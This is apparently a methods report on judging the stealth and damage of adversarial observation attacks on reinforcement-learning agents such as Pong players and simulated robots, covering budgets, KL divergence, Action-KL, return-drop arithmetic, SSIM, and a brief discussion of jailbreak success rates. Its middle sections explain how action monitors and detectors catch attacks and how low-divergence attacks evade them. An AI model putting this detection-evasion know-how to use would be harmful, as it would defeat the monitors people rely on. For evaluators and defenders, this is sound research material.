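# Measuring the stealth of adversarial attacks on AI agents

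## Adversarial attacks on agents and who might notice them

An adversarial attack on an AI agent alters what the agent sees so that it acts badly. Attacks of this kind began with image classifiers, which label pictures. A small change to the pixels could make a classifier give the wrong label, though a person would typically mistake the altered picture for the original. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) extended the technique to agents that play video games. Researchers have since used it against simulated robots and agents that read screens and web pages.

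Papers on these attacks usually claim both that the attack does harm and that it would go unnoticed. The harm is fairly easy to check. Whether the attack would go unnoticed depends on who is looking, and authors have often been vague about that. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that many papers take the attacker's need for stealth for granted and use a limit on pixel changes as a proxy for human perception.

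### One altered frame

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. After each action, the environment gives the agent a reward and a new observation. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. In the Atari game Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth until one scores 21 points, the return is the agent's score minus its opponent's.

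Huang and colleagues trained agents on Pong and other Atari games. Each agent received the last four screen images in greyscale, at 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Suppose the ball is heading for the agent's side in Pong, and on the clean images the agent's neural network gives a good move the highest score. The attacker works out whether lightening or darkening each pixel would count against that move, then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. The network now gives a different move the highest score, so the agent misses the ball and the opponent wins the point. This is called an observation attack because the attacker changes only the images that the attacked agent, or victim, receives, and not the ball, the rules or the network's weights.

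The perturbation is the difference between the altered observation and the clean one, and the budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed. In the Pong example, no pixel may change by more than ε. Huang and colleagues found that ε = 0.001 was in many cases enough to cut an agent's performance by half or more. Ordinary 8-bit images have 256 brightness levels, so a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level (the report's own arithmetic) and is lost when the image is saved. This means that no viewer could notice such an attack, but also that an attacker could not deliver it through an 8-bit image.

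Budgets in current work can be far larger. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attack DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment. They change each colour value by up to 24/255, or 24 levels. They call this a compromise, since a larger budget makes the perturbation obvious and a much smaller one barely harms the agent.

A budget limits the size of a change but not how it looks. Huang and colleagues also tried letting the attacker concentrate the same total change in a few pixels. With 28,224 input values (84 × 84 × 4) and ε = 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white (own arithmetic). In one of their Pong examples, the best use of this budget was to draw a false ball below the real one. Where the budget applies also matters. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial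 Observations*, point out that an attack on all four stacked images alters the agent's memory. Because successive stacks overlap, the attack may change the same frame several times and so exceed the stated ε.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the structure and weights of the victim's network and can calculate which changes do the most damage. "Black-box" covers several weaker positions. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), the attacker can only present inputs and observe outputs. The black-box attacker of Huang and colleagues trains a separate agent on the same game, computes perturbations against it and uses them on the victim. These perturbations still worked, but the less the attacker knew, the less damage a given ε did. We can therefore infer little from a white-box result about how conspicuous a black-box attacker would have to be to do the same harm.

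The two labels leave out a lot about attacks on agents. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who has full knowledge of the network and can read the agent's memory but not change it. The attacker also cannot rewind the game and must act before the next frame arrives.

### Why a sequence differs from a single picture

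Unlike a classifier's mistake on one picture, an agent's mistake affects what comes next, because the agent must choose its next action from the situation its last action led to. Hussenot and colleagues note that a successfully attacked agent may encounter observations very different from those it would normally see.

Errors can also build up inside the agent. DreamerV3 keeps a running internal summary of what it has seen, and Wang and colleagues argue that isolated noise fades from this summary while perturbations that keep pushing in related directions accumulate. Their tests on a simulated walking robot partly support this. Confining the perturbations to a fixed set of patterns raised the loss of return from 12.61% to 26.84%. Also smoothing them from frame to frame lowered the loss slightly, to 26.07%.

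To go unnoticed, an attacker must also keep observations consistent over time, since each one limits what can plausibly come next. A ball at the left edge of the screen cannot be at the right edge one frame later. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) found that people and software readily caught existing attacks on simple simulated machines such as a pendulum. One of their alternative attacks falsifies the first observation and then computes every later one from the machine's real dynamics. The victim sees events that are not happening but still obey the physics, even though the change to any one observation can be enormous.

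### KL divergence, with a coin

To say how far an attacked sequence departs from a normal one, Franzmeyer and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise.

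Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.0912 + 0.1116, or about 0.020 nats. If Q lands heads 90% of the time instead, the divergence is 0.511 nats. The order of the coins matters, because making P the 90% coin and Q the fair one changes the result to 0.368 nats. All these figures are this report's own calculations.

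A divergence of 0.020 nats is little help in detecting the biased coin after one flip. An observer who raises the alarm on heads flags a fair coin half the time and the biased one 60% of the time. But the divergence of independent flips adds up, so 100 flips carry about 2.04 nats. Raising the alarm at 60 heads or more then flags a fair coin about 3% of the time and the biased one about 54% of the time (own arithmetic). Franzmeyer and colleagues give the general rule that the divergence caps how well any test can separate the two cases, and when it is zero, no test beats guessing.

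An attacker can aim for zero divergence, but the attack then does less damage. In their small example, an environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the victim must act on what it sees. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the victim's expected return from 1 to 0, but anyone who counts the states shown over many episodes will find the two frequencies reversed. If the attacker always lies about the rarer state and lies half the time about the more common one, the frequencies stay at 1/3 and 2/3 and the divergence is zero, but the victim keeps an expected return of 1/6.

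The same formula is also used for actions. Wang and colleagues report Action-KL, the average divergence from the agent's action probabilities on clean frames to those on altered frames. It measures a change in behaviour, so a low value does not show that the images looked normal.

### Five observers

*SoK* (2024), a formal framework for attacks on classifiers, defines stealth relative to an observer. An input is indistinguishable only relative to a stated "distinguisher", a function that sorts inputs into two classes. For agents, it is useful to distinguish five observers.

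SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images by local brightness, contrast and structure, and gives identical images a score of 1. LPIPS measures the distance between two images using the internal features of a neural network. TempAbs is the average absolute change in the perturbation from one frame to the next.

| Observer | What it can see | Measure that speaks to it |
|---|---|---|
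| Person comparing two images | The altered frame and the clean one | How often people tell the two apart; SSIM or LPIPS as a stand-in |
| Person shown one image | The altered frame alone | Share of altered frames that people call suspicious, beside the share for clean frames |
| Person watching the agent | The altered frames in order, and the agent's conduct | Share of attacked clips that people flag, beside the share for clean clips; TempAbs for flicker only |
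| Detector reading observations | The exact values the agent receives, singly or in sequence | Detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate; KL divergence between normal and attacked sequences |
| Monitor reading actions or results | Actions, rewards or the agent's own estimates | Detection rate and time to alarm; return drop as a guide to how visible the harm is |

SSIM and LPIPS are full-reference measures, so only the person in the first row, who has the clean image, can compute them. That person could be a researcher in a laboratory, or perhaps someone investigating an attack afterwards. Such an observer would be odd in a running system, because anyone who had the clean image in time could give it to the agent.

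Gilmer and colleagues call an input "indistinguishable" if a viewer can't tell it from the original, and "non-suspicious" if a viewer who sees only that input has no reason to doubt it. In their example of a disguise, how far a made-up face differs from the bare one matters only if the defender has seen the bare one. Similarly, if an attacker replaces a game frame with a genuine frame from another moment, the new frame may score poorly on SSIM against the one it replaced, but a person who sees it alone has no reason to suspect it. Tekgul and colleagues exclude this kind of swap from their study as too easy to detect, which is probably true for somebody following the game.

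TempAbs partly captures what that third observer would notice, because it measures flicker, but it misses visible patterns that stay the same from frame to frame. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that adds one fixed pattern to every frame of Pong. Its TempAbs is necessarily zero, but its SSIM is 0.344, the lowest of the six attacks they compared on that game. TempAbs also does not detect broken physics, and computing it requires the perturbation, which a spectator does not have.

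A detector isn't limited to what people can see, so even if an image score predicted human judgement, it might not predict whether a detector would flag the image. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore reports SSIM alongside the results of two detectors, each run on 1,000 altered game states per attack.

A monitor may look only at the agent's actions, not at images. Tekgul and colleagues built one that learns which actions normally follow which and raises an alarm when the current episode departs from that pattern. In Pong, it caught all five attacks they tried without a false alarm, even at a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the perturbation small did not hide the attack because the monitor read only actions. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) measures stealth both by the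 size of the perturbation and with a detector of abnormal actions. Action-KL cannot replace a test with such a detector because it compares what the agent does with what it would have done on the clean frame, which a monitor has no way to know.

### Unnoticed by whom?

Before choosing a measure of stealth, an evaluator has to specify who might notice the attack, what information that observer has, how long the attack must go unnoticed, and the observer's false-alarm rate.

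The information available to an observer includes knowledge of what is normal, as well as access to images. Tekgul and colleagues' monitor first learns from clean episodes in a safe setting, and the volunteers in a study by Franzmeyer and colleagues first watched a clean video of each machine. Either might have been worse at detecting attacks without that preparation.

Detection can depend on how long an attack lasts. The same monitor did less well in Breakout, another Atari game, because attacked episodes often ended before it had observed enough actions. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the learning time an attacker needs to become undetectable with the time an agent needs to detect the attack from deviations in its own value estimates.

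A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unattacked cases that an observer marks as attacked. Franzmeyer and colleagues asked ten people to judge short clips of two simulated machines, some of which were under a learned attack trained to do harm while keeping the KL divergence from normal sequences low. The participants flagged 32.4% of the attacked clips and 34.2% of the clean ones. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference, but the results give no sign that they could tell the two apart. The automatic detector in the same work was set to a false-alarm rate of 3%, so if it had flagged 32% of attacked episodes, it would have been detecting many of the attacks.

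## Measuring damage and changed behaviour

Evaluations measure damage and changed behaviour separately because an attack can change an agent's actions at every step while barely affecting its performance, or make it lose the game by changing only a few actions. Damage is easier to define, but the percentage usually reported depends on several choices that aren't visible from the number alone.

### Return drop and its zero point

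Let R_nat be the average return without an attack and R_atk the average return under attack. Wang and colleagues define the return drop as

Drop% = (R_nat − R_atk) / R_nat × 100.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, tested several attacks on simulated robots. The return of their two-legged walker fell from 4,620 without an attack to 914 under the strongest one, a drop of 80% (own calculation).

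In the formula, a return of zero means that the agent achieved nothing. This is roughly right for the walker but wrong for Pong, where the worst possible return is −21. Tekgul and colleagues say that attacks which lower a Pong agent's return from 21 to −21 destroy up to 100% of its performance, but the formula gives a drop of 200%. An agent that falls from 21 to 3 has a return drop of 86% but has lost only 43% of the 42-point range (own arithmetic).

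The formula gives the wrong sign when returns are negative. In Reacher, a simulated arm loses reward for being away from a target. Zhang and colleagues report an average return of −4.37 without an attack and −27.87 under the strongest attack. The penalty is more than six times as large, yet the formula gives a return drop of −538% (own arithmetic), as if the attack had helped.

The remedy is to fix the bottom of the scale as well as the top by dividing by R_nat − R_floor. The floor could be the lowest possible score, the score of an agent that acts at random, or the result of the strongest attack tested. Franzmeyer and colleagues scale their damage score using the victim's unattacked return and the best result an adversary achieved. With that kind of floor, the strongest attack scores 100% however little damage it does, and adding a stronger attack lowers every other score. Within one task,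 the choice of floor doesn't change which attack ranks first, as long as the divisor stays positive. The choice does matter when averaging percentages over several tasks or when describing a drop of 86% as nearly total.

The timing of an attack also affects the percentage. Wang and colleagues start their attacks after 200 of an episode's 1,000 steps but count the reward from all 1,000, including what the agent earned before the attack. If reward arrives evenly, an attack that stops the agent from earning anything more lowers the total by only 80%. On the same assumption, their 26.07% drop on the walking task is 32.6% of the reward the agent would have earned after the attack began (own arithmetic). Pong points arrive unevenly, so correcting the Pong results would require a record of when each point was scored.

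### How many episodes

Returns vary from one episode to the next even when nobody interferes. One of the weaker attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests left the walker with an average of 4,469 over 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 716. The return drop is 3.3%, and a 95% interval runs from about −1.2% to 7.7%, so the data do not rule out an attack that does no harm. Had there been only five episodes with the same spread, the interval would have run from about −16% to 23%. (These figures are own arithmetic, using Student's t.)

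The average return without an attack is also an estimate. Zhang and colleagues' simulated humanoid averaged 5,271 without an attack and 5,648 with random noise added to its observations. The noise probably didn't help the robot walk better. Returns without an attack had a standard deviation of 1,074, against 87 with noise, which suggests that a few bad episodes lowered the unattacked average. An attack measured against that average would look weaker than it is.

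An evaluation should therefore give an interval for the drop itself that includes the uncertainty in the baseline. Running the clean and attacked episodes from the same random seeds helps, because the evaluator can then use the difference within each pair. Returns are often lopsided, with many good episodes and a few early falls, so a bootstrap, which resamples the episodes many times and recomputes the drop each time, is safer than a formula that assumes a bell curve. Neither method is reliable with five episodes, and it is better to print all five returns. Wang and colleagues ran one episode for each of five seeds and give averages without any spread. All seven of their Pong averages are whole numbers, although an average of five games can move in steps of 0.2. The games may have barely differed, but readers can't tell without the spread or the individual returns.

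A confidence interval computed over episodes applies only to the one trained agent that played them, so a claim about a training method needs several agents. Zhang and colleagues trained each robot at least 15 times with the standard method and with their own, and plotted the spread of results across agents.

### Failed tasks and attack success rates

A lower return doesn't always mean a failed task. Tekgul and colleagues also report a losing rate for Pong, the share of games the agent loses. In one test, they gave the agent a defence that predicts the next frame and uses the prediction to correct the agent's actions. An attack cut the agent's average return from 21 to 9.4, a drop of 55% (own arithmetic), but the agent lost none of ten games. With only ten games, the true losing rate could be as high as about 31% (own arithmetic, 95% exact interval).

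Failure rates can also take detection into account. In the same comparison, a game does not count as lost if the monitor raises an alarm before the end. The monitor therefore has a losing rate of zero against every attack, although it does not improve the agent's play. Franzmeyer and colleagues similarly set the attacker's score to zero in every episode that the detector flags. Both are reasonable summaries of a defended system, but readers also need the unadjusted figure to know how much harm an attack does. Some attacks do not aim to make the agent fail. An attack on a web agent, for example, may leave the user's task intact so that nothing seems wrong.

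For attacks with a specific goal, papers usually report an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that this name is misleading, because the figure usually counts goals achieved rather than attacks that worked. Their main example is jailbreaking, or getting a language model to answer requests it should refuse. In one published comparison, a new method scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31. But the new method had 392 tries at each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising answer, while the older one had a single try. If each try works 1% of the time, at least one of 392 will work 98% of the time.

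The same problem arises with agents. An attacker who can replay an episode until something works has a different task from one who gets a single live game, and each failed try gives an observer another chance to notice the attack. Comparing an attack with a crude baseline given the same number of tries shows how much the method adds. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each plain request and reached a success rate of 0.83 on a Llama 2 model, against 0.88 reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks, though with a different judge. For observation attacks, the natural baseline is random noise within the same budget. Zhang and colleagues and Tekgul and colleagues both include it.

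Papers also differ in what they count as a success. When Tekgul and colleagues build a perturbation to use on every frame, they stop once it changes the agent's choice in 95% of the training states. Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues (2017) are stricter in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, where they count a perturbation as an attack only if it makes the agent more likely to take the worst available action. Any wrong label counts as a success against an image classifier, but changing an agent's action may do little harm because its second-best action may be nearly as good as its best.

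When success needs a judgement, the judge's errors enter the rate. If a fraction s of attacks truly succeed, the measured rate is on average

(share of successes the judge recognises) × s + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − s).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time (s = 0.5) on each of two systems, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46. This happens if the judge recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes on the first system, but recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the second (own arithmetic). Because the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both systems, studies have to report its error rates for each system and each attack. A judge is often needed for agents that book flights or answer email, though not for those that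 play Pong.

### Action-KL

Action-KL averages, over the attacked steps, the divergence between the agent's action probabilities on the clean frame o and on the altered frame õ. For an agent that chooses from a list of actions, the divergence at one step is

KL = Σ π(a|o) ln [π(a|o) / π(a|õ)],

where π(a|o) is the probability of action a on seeing o, and the sum runs over all actions.

Robots usually need continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. The agent's network then gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and the agent draws its action from the normal (Gaussian) distribution they define. With mean μ₁ and spread σ₁ on the clean frame, and μ₂ and σ₂ on the altered one,

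KL = ½ [ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/σ₂² − 1].

If the agent draws the force on each joint separately, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for each joint, so it tends to be higher for robots with more joints.

When the two spreads are equal, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). Suppose an attack shifts the mean action by 0.1. At σ = 0.1 the divergence is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 nats, and at σ = 0.01 it is 0.01/0.0002 = 50 nats (own arithmetic). The robot's average movement changes by the same amount in both cases, but the divergence is a hundred times larger in the second because that agent's actions vary less from one choice to the next. Action-KL values therefore cannot be compared across agents, or even across two training stages of one agent.

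Some agents always take the action with the highest score, so their choices have no spread. The KL divergence between two different deterministic choices is infinite, so an evaluator has to add randomness that the agent doesn't use. For example, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise of a chosen size to one such agent's actions for analysis. A paper should state the amount of noise added, because it sets the scale of the result.

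Agents with memory raise another difficulty. DreamerV3 acts on both the current frame and a running summary of past frames, but Wang and colleagues' formula uses only the current frame. An evaluator could give the clean frame to the agent while its memory is still corrupted by earlier perturbations, which isolates the effect of the latest one. Alternatively, the evaluator could run a second copy of the agent on only clean frames, which captures the attack's cumulative effect. The two methods can give very different results for the same attack.

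### Large changes with little harm

An agent might choose between three actions with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, where the actions lead to future returns of 10, 9.9 and 0. One attack swaps the first two probabilities. The divergence is 4.45 nats, but the expected return falls by only 0.097 because the second action is almost as good as the first. Another attack moves 0.2 of the probability from the first action to the third. The divergence is 0.19 nats, and the expected return falls by 2. The second attack changes behaviour far less but lowers the expected return about 20 times as much (own arithmetic).

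Zhang and colleagues' results show the same pattern. One of their attacks looks for the perturbation that maximises the KL divergence between the clean and altered action distributions. On the walker, it reduced the return from 4,620 to 4,469, about the same as random noise, which reduced it to 4,480. Another attack had the same budget but used a learned estimate of how much return each action leads to, and it cut the return to 914. However, the KL-maximising attack cut the humanoid's return by 78% (own arithmetic), so a large change in behaviour is sometimes enough to cause serious damage. Wang and colleagues also found that the attack with the highest Action-KL on their walking task was not the most harmful.

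A small change in behaviour can do great damage if it comes at the right moment. In Pong, the agent's moves hardly matter while the ball is travelling away, but a wrong move as the ball arrives can lose the point. Tekgul and colleagues call such moments critical states, and identify them by how strongly the agent prefers some actions to others. Suppose one wrong move is enough to lose a point, and an attacker causes one on each of 21 points, for a total of 21 in 1,000 steps. The agent loses every point, but if each wrong move adds 1 nat, the Action-KL averaged over the episode is 0.021 nats (own arithmetic). An attack that adds 0.2 nats of harmless changes to every step has an Action-KL almost ten times higher.

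The size of the change does put a ceiling on the damage, but a very high one. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The loss of expected return, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, is at most

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest total variation distance),

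where the last term is the greatest change in action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause in any state. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 19,802. But discounted returns can never differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound tells us something only when the total variation distance is below about 0.01 (own arithmetic). The bound also depends on the worst state, whereas Action-KL is an average. A moderate Action-KL therefore guarantees nothing about the damage.

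### The same change as evidence

Changed behaviour can also give an attack away. Let P be the distribution of what a monitor sees in normal running, and Q the distribution under attack. If the monitor knows both, it can add up

L = Σ ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

over its observations x and raise the alarm when L falls below a threshold. This is the likelihood-ratio test. For the fair coin and the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, each head lowers L by 0.182 and each tail raises it by 0.223 (own arithmetic). By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, on which Franzmeyer and colleagues build, no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer attacks.

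In normal running, L rises on average by KL(P‖Q) per observation, so the two cases drift apart. Stein's lemma turns this into a rate. If the false-alarm rate is fixed and the n observations are independent, the chance of missing the attack falls roughly as

exp(−n × KL(P‖Q)).

Wang and colleagues report 0.184 nats a step for their attack on Pong. At a similar 0.2 nats a step, a detector needs about 23 steps to reach a miss rate of 1% (own arithmetic, n = ln(100)/0.2).

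Stein's lemma describes what happens as n grows, so the figure of 23 steps is optimistic for a short run. Franzmeyer and colleagues give a bound that holds for any n and links both kinds of error to the divergence. Under this bound, keeping false alarms and misses both at 1% takes at least 23 steps, but 23 may not be enough. For Gaussian observations with equal spread, the best test needs 55. After 23 steps, that test could hold misses to 1% only by raising a false alarm in 24% of normal runs (own arithmetic). Even 55 steps is a small part of a 1,000-step episode.

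Much weaker evidence also accumulates. Suppose an attack produces only 0.001 nats a step. Pinsker's inequality states that

total variation distance ≤ √(KL/2).

The total variation distance is also the largest possible gap between a test's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. For one step, this gap is at most √0.0005, or about 2.2 percentage points, so a monitor that sees a single step can do little better than guess. Over 1,000 independent steps, the divergence adds up to 1 nat and the limit rises to √0.5, or about 71 points (own arithmetic).

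This is an upper limit, and a real monitor may fall well short of it. In the Gaussian case, at 1 nat, the best test catches 41% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, or 18% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The per-step figure can't support a claim that the attack is undetectable over an episode. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a monitor's advantage stays below 10 points only if the total for the episode is below 0.02 nats, which is 0.00002 nats a step over 1,000 steps. Above 2 nats in total, the inequality places no limit on the advantage (own arithmetic). Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore limit the divergence of the whole trajectory (the full sequence of observations and actions) rather than that of each step.

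### What the monitor has to know

These calculations assume that steps are independent, but an agent's successive actions are related. When steps depend on one another, the whole-trajectory divergence is still a sum, but each term must measure the divergence a step adds given everything before it. If every observation repeated the first, for example, 1,000 of them would carry no more evidence than one. Multiplying an average Action-KL by the episode length can therefore give the wrong total.

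The likelihood-ratio test also requires the distributions of both normal and attacked behaviour. Defenders can estimate the first from clean episodes, but they rarely know in advance how an attack will look. A monitor that has to watch for anything unusual will usually need more steps than the likelihood-ratio test.

The third assumption is the easiest to overlook. A monitor can use the change that Action-KL measures only if it has an independent view of the true state, such as one from a second camera that the attacker doesn't control. With that view, it could detect that the agent keeps moving down when its normal policy would move up.

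Without such a view, a monitor may see only the altered frames and the agent's actions. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' formulas for the two trajectory distributions, the agent's action probabilities are the same factor in both, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio. The agent applies its usual policy to the altered frames, so however high the Action-KL, its actions add no evidence of an attack, and any evidence must come from the frames themselves.

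A monitor that sees only actions can miss an attack that greatly changes how the agent responds to each situation. For example, an agent might face one of two situations at random at each step, going left 90% of the time in one and right 90% of the time in the other. An attack that makes each situation look like the other produces an Action-KL of 1.76 nats. But the agent still goes left half the time overall, with no pattern from step to step, so the actions alone carry zero nats of evidence (own arithmetic). Attacks in real games seldom leave the pattern of actions so unchanged, and Tekgul and colleagues' action monitor detects them in Pong by measuring the KL divergence between the usual pattern of successive actions and the current one.

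A high Action-KL can therefore count for or against an attack. Wang and colleagues treat higher values as better for the attacker because they see the change in behaviour as a sign of impact, but the same change exposes the attack to a monitor that can see the true state. A paper that reports Action-KL must state whether it is using the metric to measure impact or exposure. If it is measuring impact, it should also report the drop in return to show that the change did harm. If it is measuring exposure, it should specify the monitor and what that monitor can see, and report the divergence over the whole episode.

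## Calculating SSIM and other image-similarity scores

Evaluators measure how much an attack changed the images by comparing each altered frame with its clean original. The scores include the largest pixel change and the distance between a neural network's representations of the two images, and different scores can rank the same attacks differently.

### Pixel norms

A norm turns the perturbation, which has one value per pixel, into a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel, which the budget ε limits. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Papers often express this information as the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared change, or as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE) decibels for 8-bit images. A higher PSNR means a smaller error.

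Suppose an attack randomly raises or lowers every pixel of an 84 × 84 greyscale frame by 24 levels. The L∞ norm is 24, the L2 norm is 2,016 and the PSNR is 20.5 decibels. Turning 62 black pixels white, roughly an 8 × 8 square, gives almost the same L2 norm and PSNR (own arithmetic), even though the first attack covers the frame in grain and the second draws a solid object. The L∞ norm distinguishes the two attacks (24 against 255), but it is 24 for both random grain and an even brightening of the whole frame.

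In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) call pixel norms a poor proxy for human perception. Rescaling the norms doesn't help much. For example, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) divide the perturbation's norm by the clean image's norm. Shifting every pixel by 24 then scores 0.24 on a patch of brightness 100 and 0.12 on a patch of brightness 200, and the score is undefined on a black patch (own calculation).

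### Building SSIM from local statistics

In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) proposed SSIM as an alternative to measuring the size of errors. They assumed that human vision is highly adapted to picking out structure, so an image-quality score should measure how much structure a distortion destroys.

The SSIM calculation starts with a small window at the same position in the clean image x and the altered image y. It uses five numbers from the window: the mean brightness of each image (μx and μy), the variance of each (σx² and σy²), and their covariance (σxy). The covariance is the average product of the two images' deviations from their own means. It is positive when both images get lighter and darker in the same places, near zero when their patterns are unrelated, and negative when one pattern reverses the other.

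As *Hitchhiker's Guide to Super-Resolution* (2022) explains, SSIM compares two quantities a and b with the function

S(a, b, c) = (2ab + c) / (a² + b² + c),

which equals 1 when a and b are the same and falls towards 0 as one becomes much larger than the other. Applied to the two means, it gives a luminance term. Applied to the two standard deviations, it gives a contrast term. A third term, for structure, is close to the correlation between the two patches:

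(σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃).

SSIM multiplies the three terms, and in principle each can have its own exponent. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives the usual choice, which sets every exponent to 1 and C₃ to half of C₂. The contrast and structure terms then merge, leaving two factors:

SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)] × [(2σxy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)].

The constants are C₁ = (k₁L)² and C₂ = (k₂L)², where L is the data range, or the width of the pixel-value scale. With L = 255 and the customary k₁ = 0.01 and k₂ = 0.03, C₁ is 6.5 and C₂ is 58.5. The constants keep the formula stable when means or variances are close to zero. *DSSIM* (2022) points out that without them, SSIM becomes an older score called the universal quality index. Comparing two identical black patches with that score would mean dividing zero by zero.

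The window then moves across the image, giving a score at each position, and the SSIM of the whole image is the average of these scores. The result lies between −1 and 1, and only identical images score 1.

### The same change of 24 on four patches

The table applies the formula to four cases. In each one, every pixel changes by exactly 24 levels out of 255, so the L∞ norm, the MSE and the PSNR are the same in all four. The noise raises half the pixels and lowers the other half, in a pattern unrelated to the image. All the scores are this report's own calculations.

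| Clean patch | Change | Luminance factor | Contrast and structure factor | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, mean 100 | Random ±24 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Textured, variance 2,000 | Random ±24 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Flat, mean 100 | +24 everywhere | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Black | +24 everywhere | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Rearranging the two factors shows where these numbers come from. The first is

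1 − (μx − μy)² / (μx² + μy² + C₁),

and the second is

1 − (variance of the perturbation) / (σx² + σy² + C₂).

Each SSIM factor subtracts from 1 a squared error divided by a measure of what is already in the patch. *Structural Similarity Index SSIMplified* (Larkin, 2015) criticises SSIM on these grounds, arguing that its covariance term is the mean squared error in another form and that the whole score is essentially a normalised error.

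In all four cases the squared error is 24², or 576, and only the divisor differs. For noise on the flat patch, the divisor is the noise variance plus 58.5, or 634.5, so the fraction is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. On the textured patch, the variances of the two images raise the divisor to 4,634.5. An even shift leaves the variances and the covariance unchanged, so it can affect only the first factor, where the divisor is 25,382.5 for the patch of mean 100 and 582.5 for the black one.

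The low score for noise on a flat surface has some basis in perception, because people notice a change more easily on a smooth area than on a busy one. This effect is called contrast masking, and Guo and colleagues include a separate measure that divides each pixel's change by the standard deviation of its surroundings. The score of 0.01 for the brightened black patch is harder to defend, because the patch would still look almost black. A standard sRGB screen shows a pixel value of 24 at less than 1% of its full brightness (own arithmetic). *Understanding SSIM* warns that the index can give unexpected and unintuitive results on both realistic and artificial images.

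Game frames often consist of a few small objects on a flat background. If 90% of the windows in a frame resemble the flat patch and 10% resemble the textured one, random ±24 noise scores 0.17. With the proportions reversed, it scores 0.80. If the background is black, the negative half of the noise disappears because pixel values can't go below zero, and the score is again about 0.01 (own arithmetic). A low SSIM on a simple game may therefore reflect the background more than the attack. Comparing scores between games, or between a game and a set of photographs, doesn't show which attack is better hidden.

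SSIM can also greatly overstate how similar two frames look. Suppose an attacker draws a false ball of 2 × 2 pixels on the flat background of an 84 × 84 frame. With an 11 × 11 window, the ball overlaps 144 of the 7,056 windows. Even if all 144 score zero, the average is 0.98, or 0.97 if the software leaves out windows that extend past the edge of the frame (own arithmetic). A viewer could see the ball and the agent might chase it, but the frame would score higher than one with faint noise everywhere.

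Real perturbations are not random noise, so their covariance with the image also affects SSIM. In a textured patch with a variance of 2,000 and only two brightness levels, an attack that moves both levels 24 closer to their mean, fading the texture, scores 0.77, while one that moves them 24 further away scores 0.92 (own arithmetic). SSIM falls more when an attack weakens a pattern than when it strengthens the pattern by the same amount.

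### Settings that change the result

Two papers can both report "SSIM" but calculate it differently. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares widely used implementations with different designs. The flat patch with ±24 noise, which scores 0.09 under the usual settings, shows how much such differences matter.

The constants and the data range have the largest effect. Guo and colleagues state that they set C₁ and C₂ to 0.01 and 0.03, but those are the customary values of k₁ and k₂, so this may only be loose notation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the software really uses 0.03 for C₂, the patch scores 0.77. If someone leaves the data range L at 255 for the same pixel values, C₂ far outweighs the other terms and the score is above 0.999 (own arithmetic). Readers can't detect either mistake from the published score.

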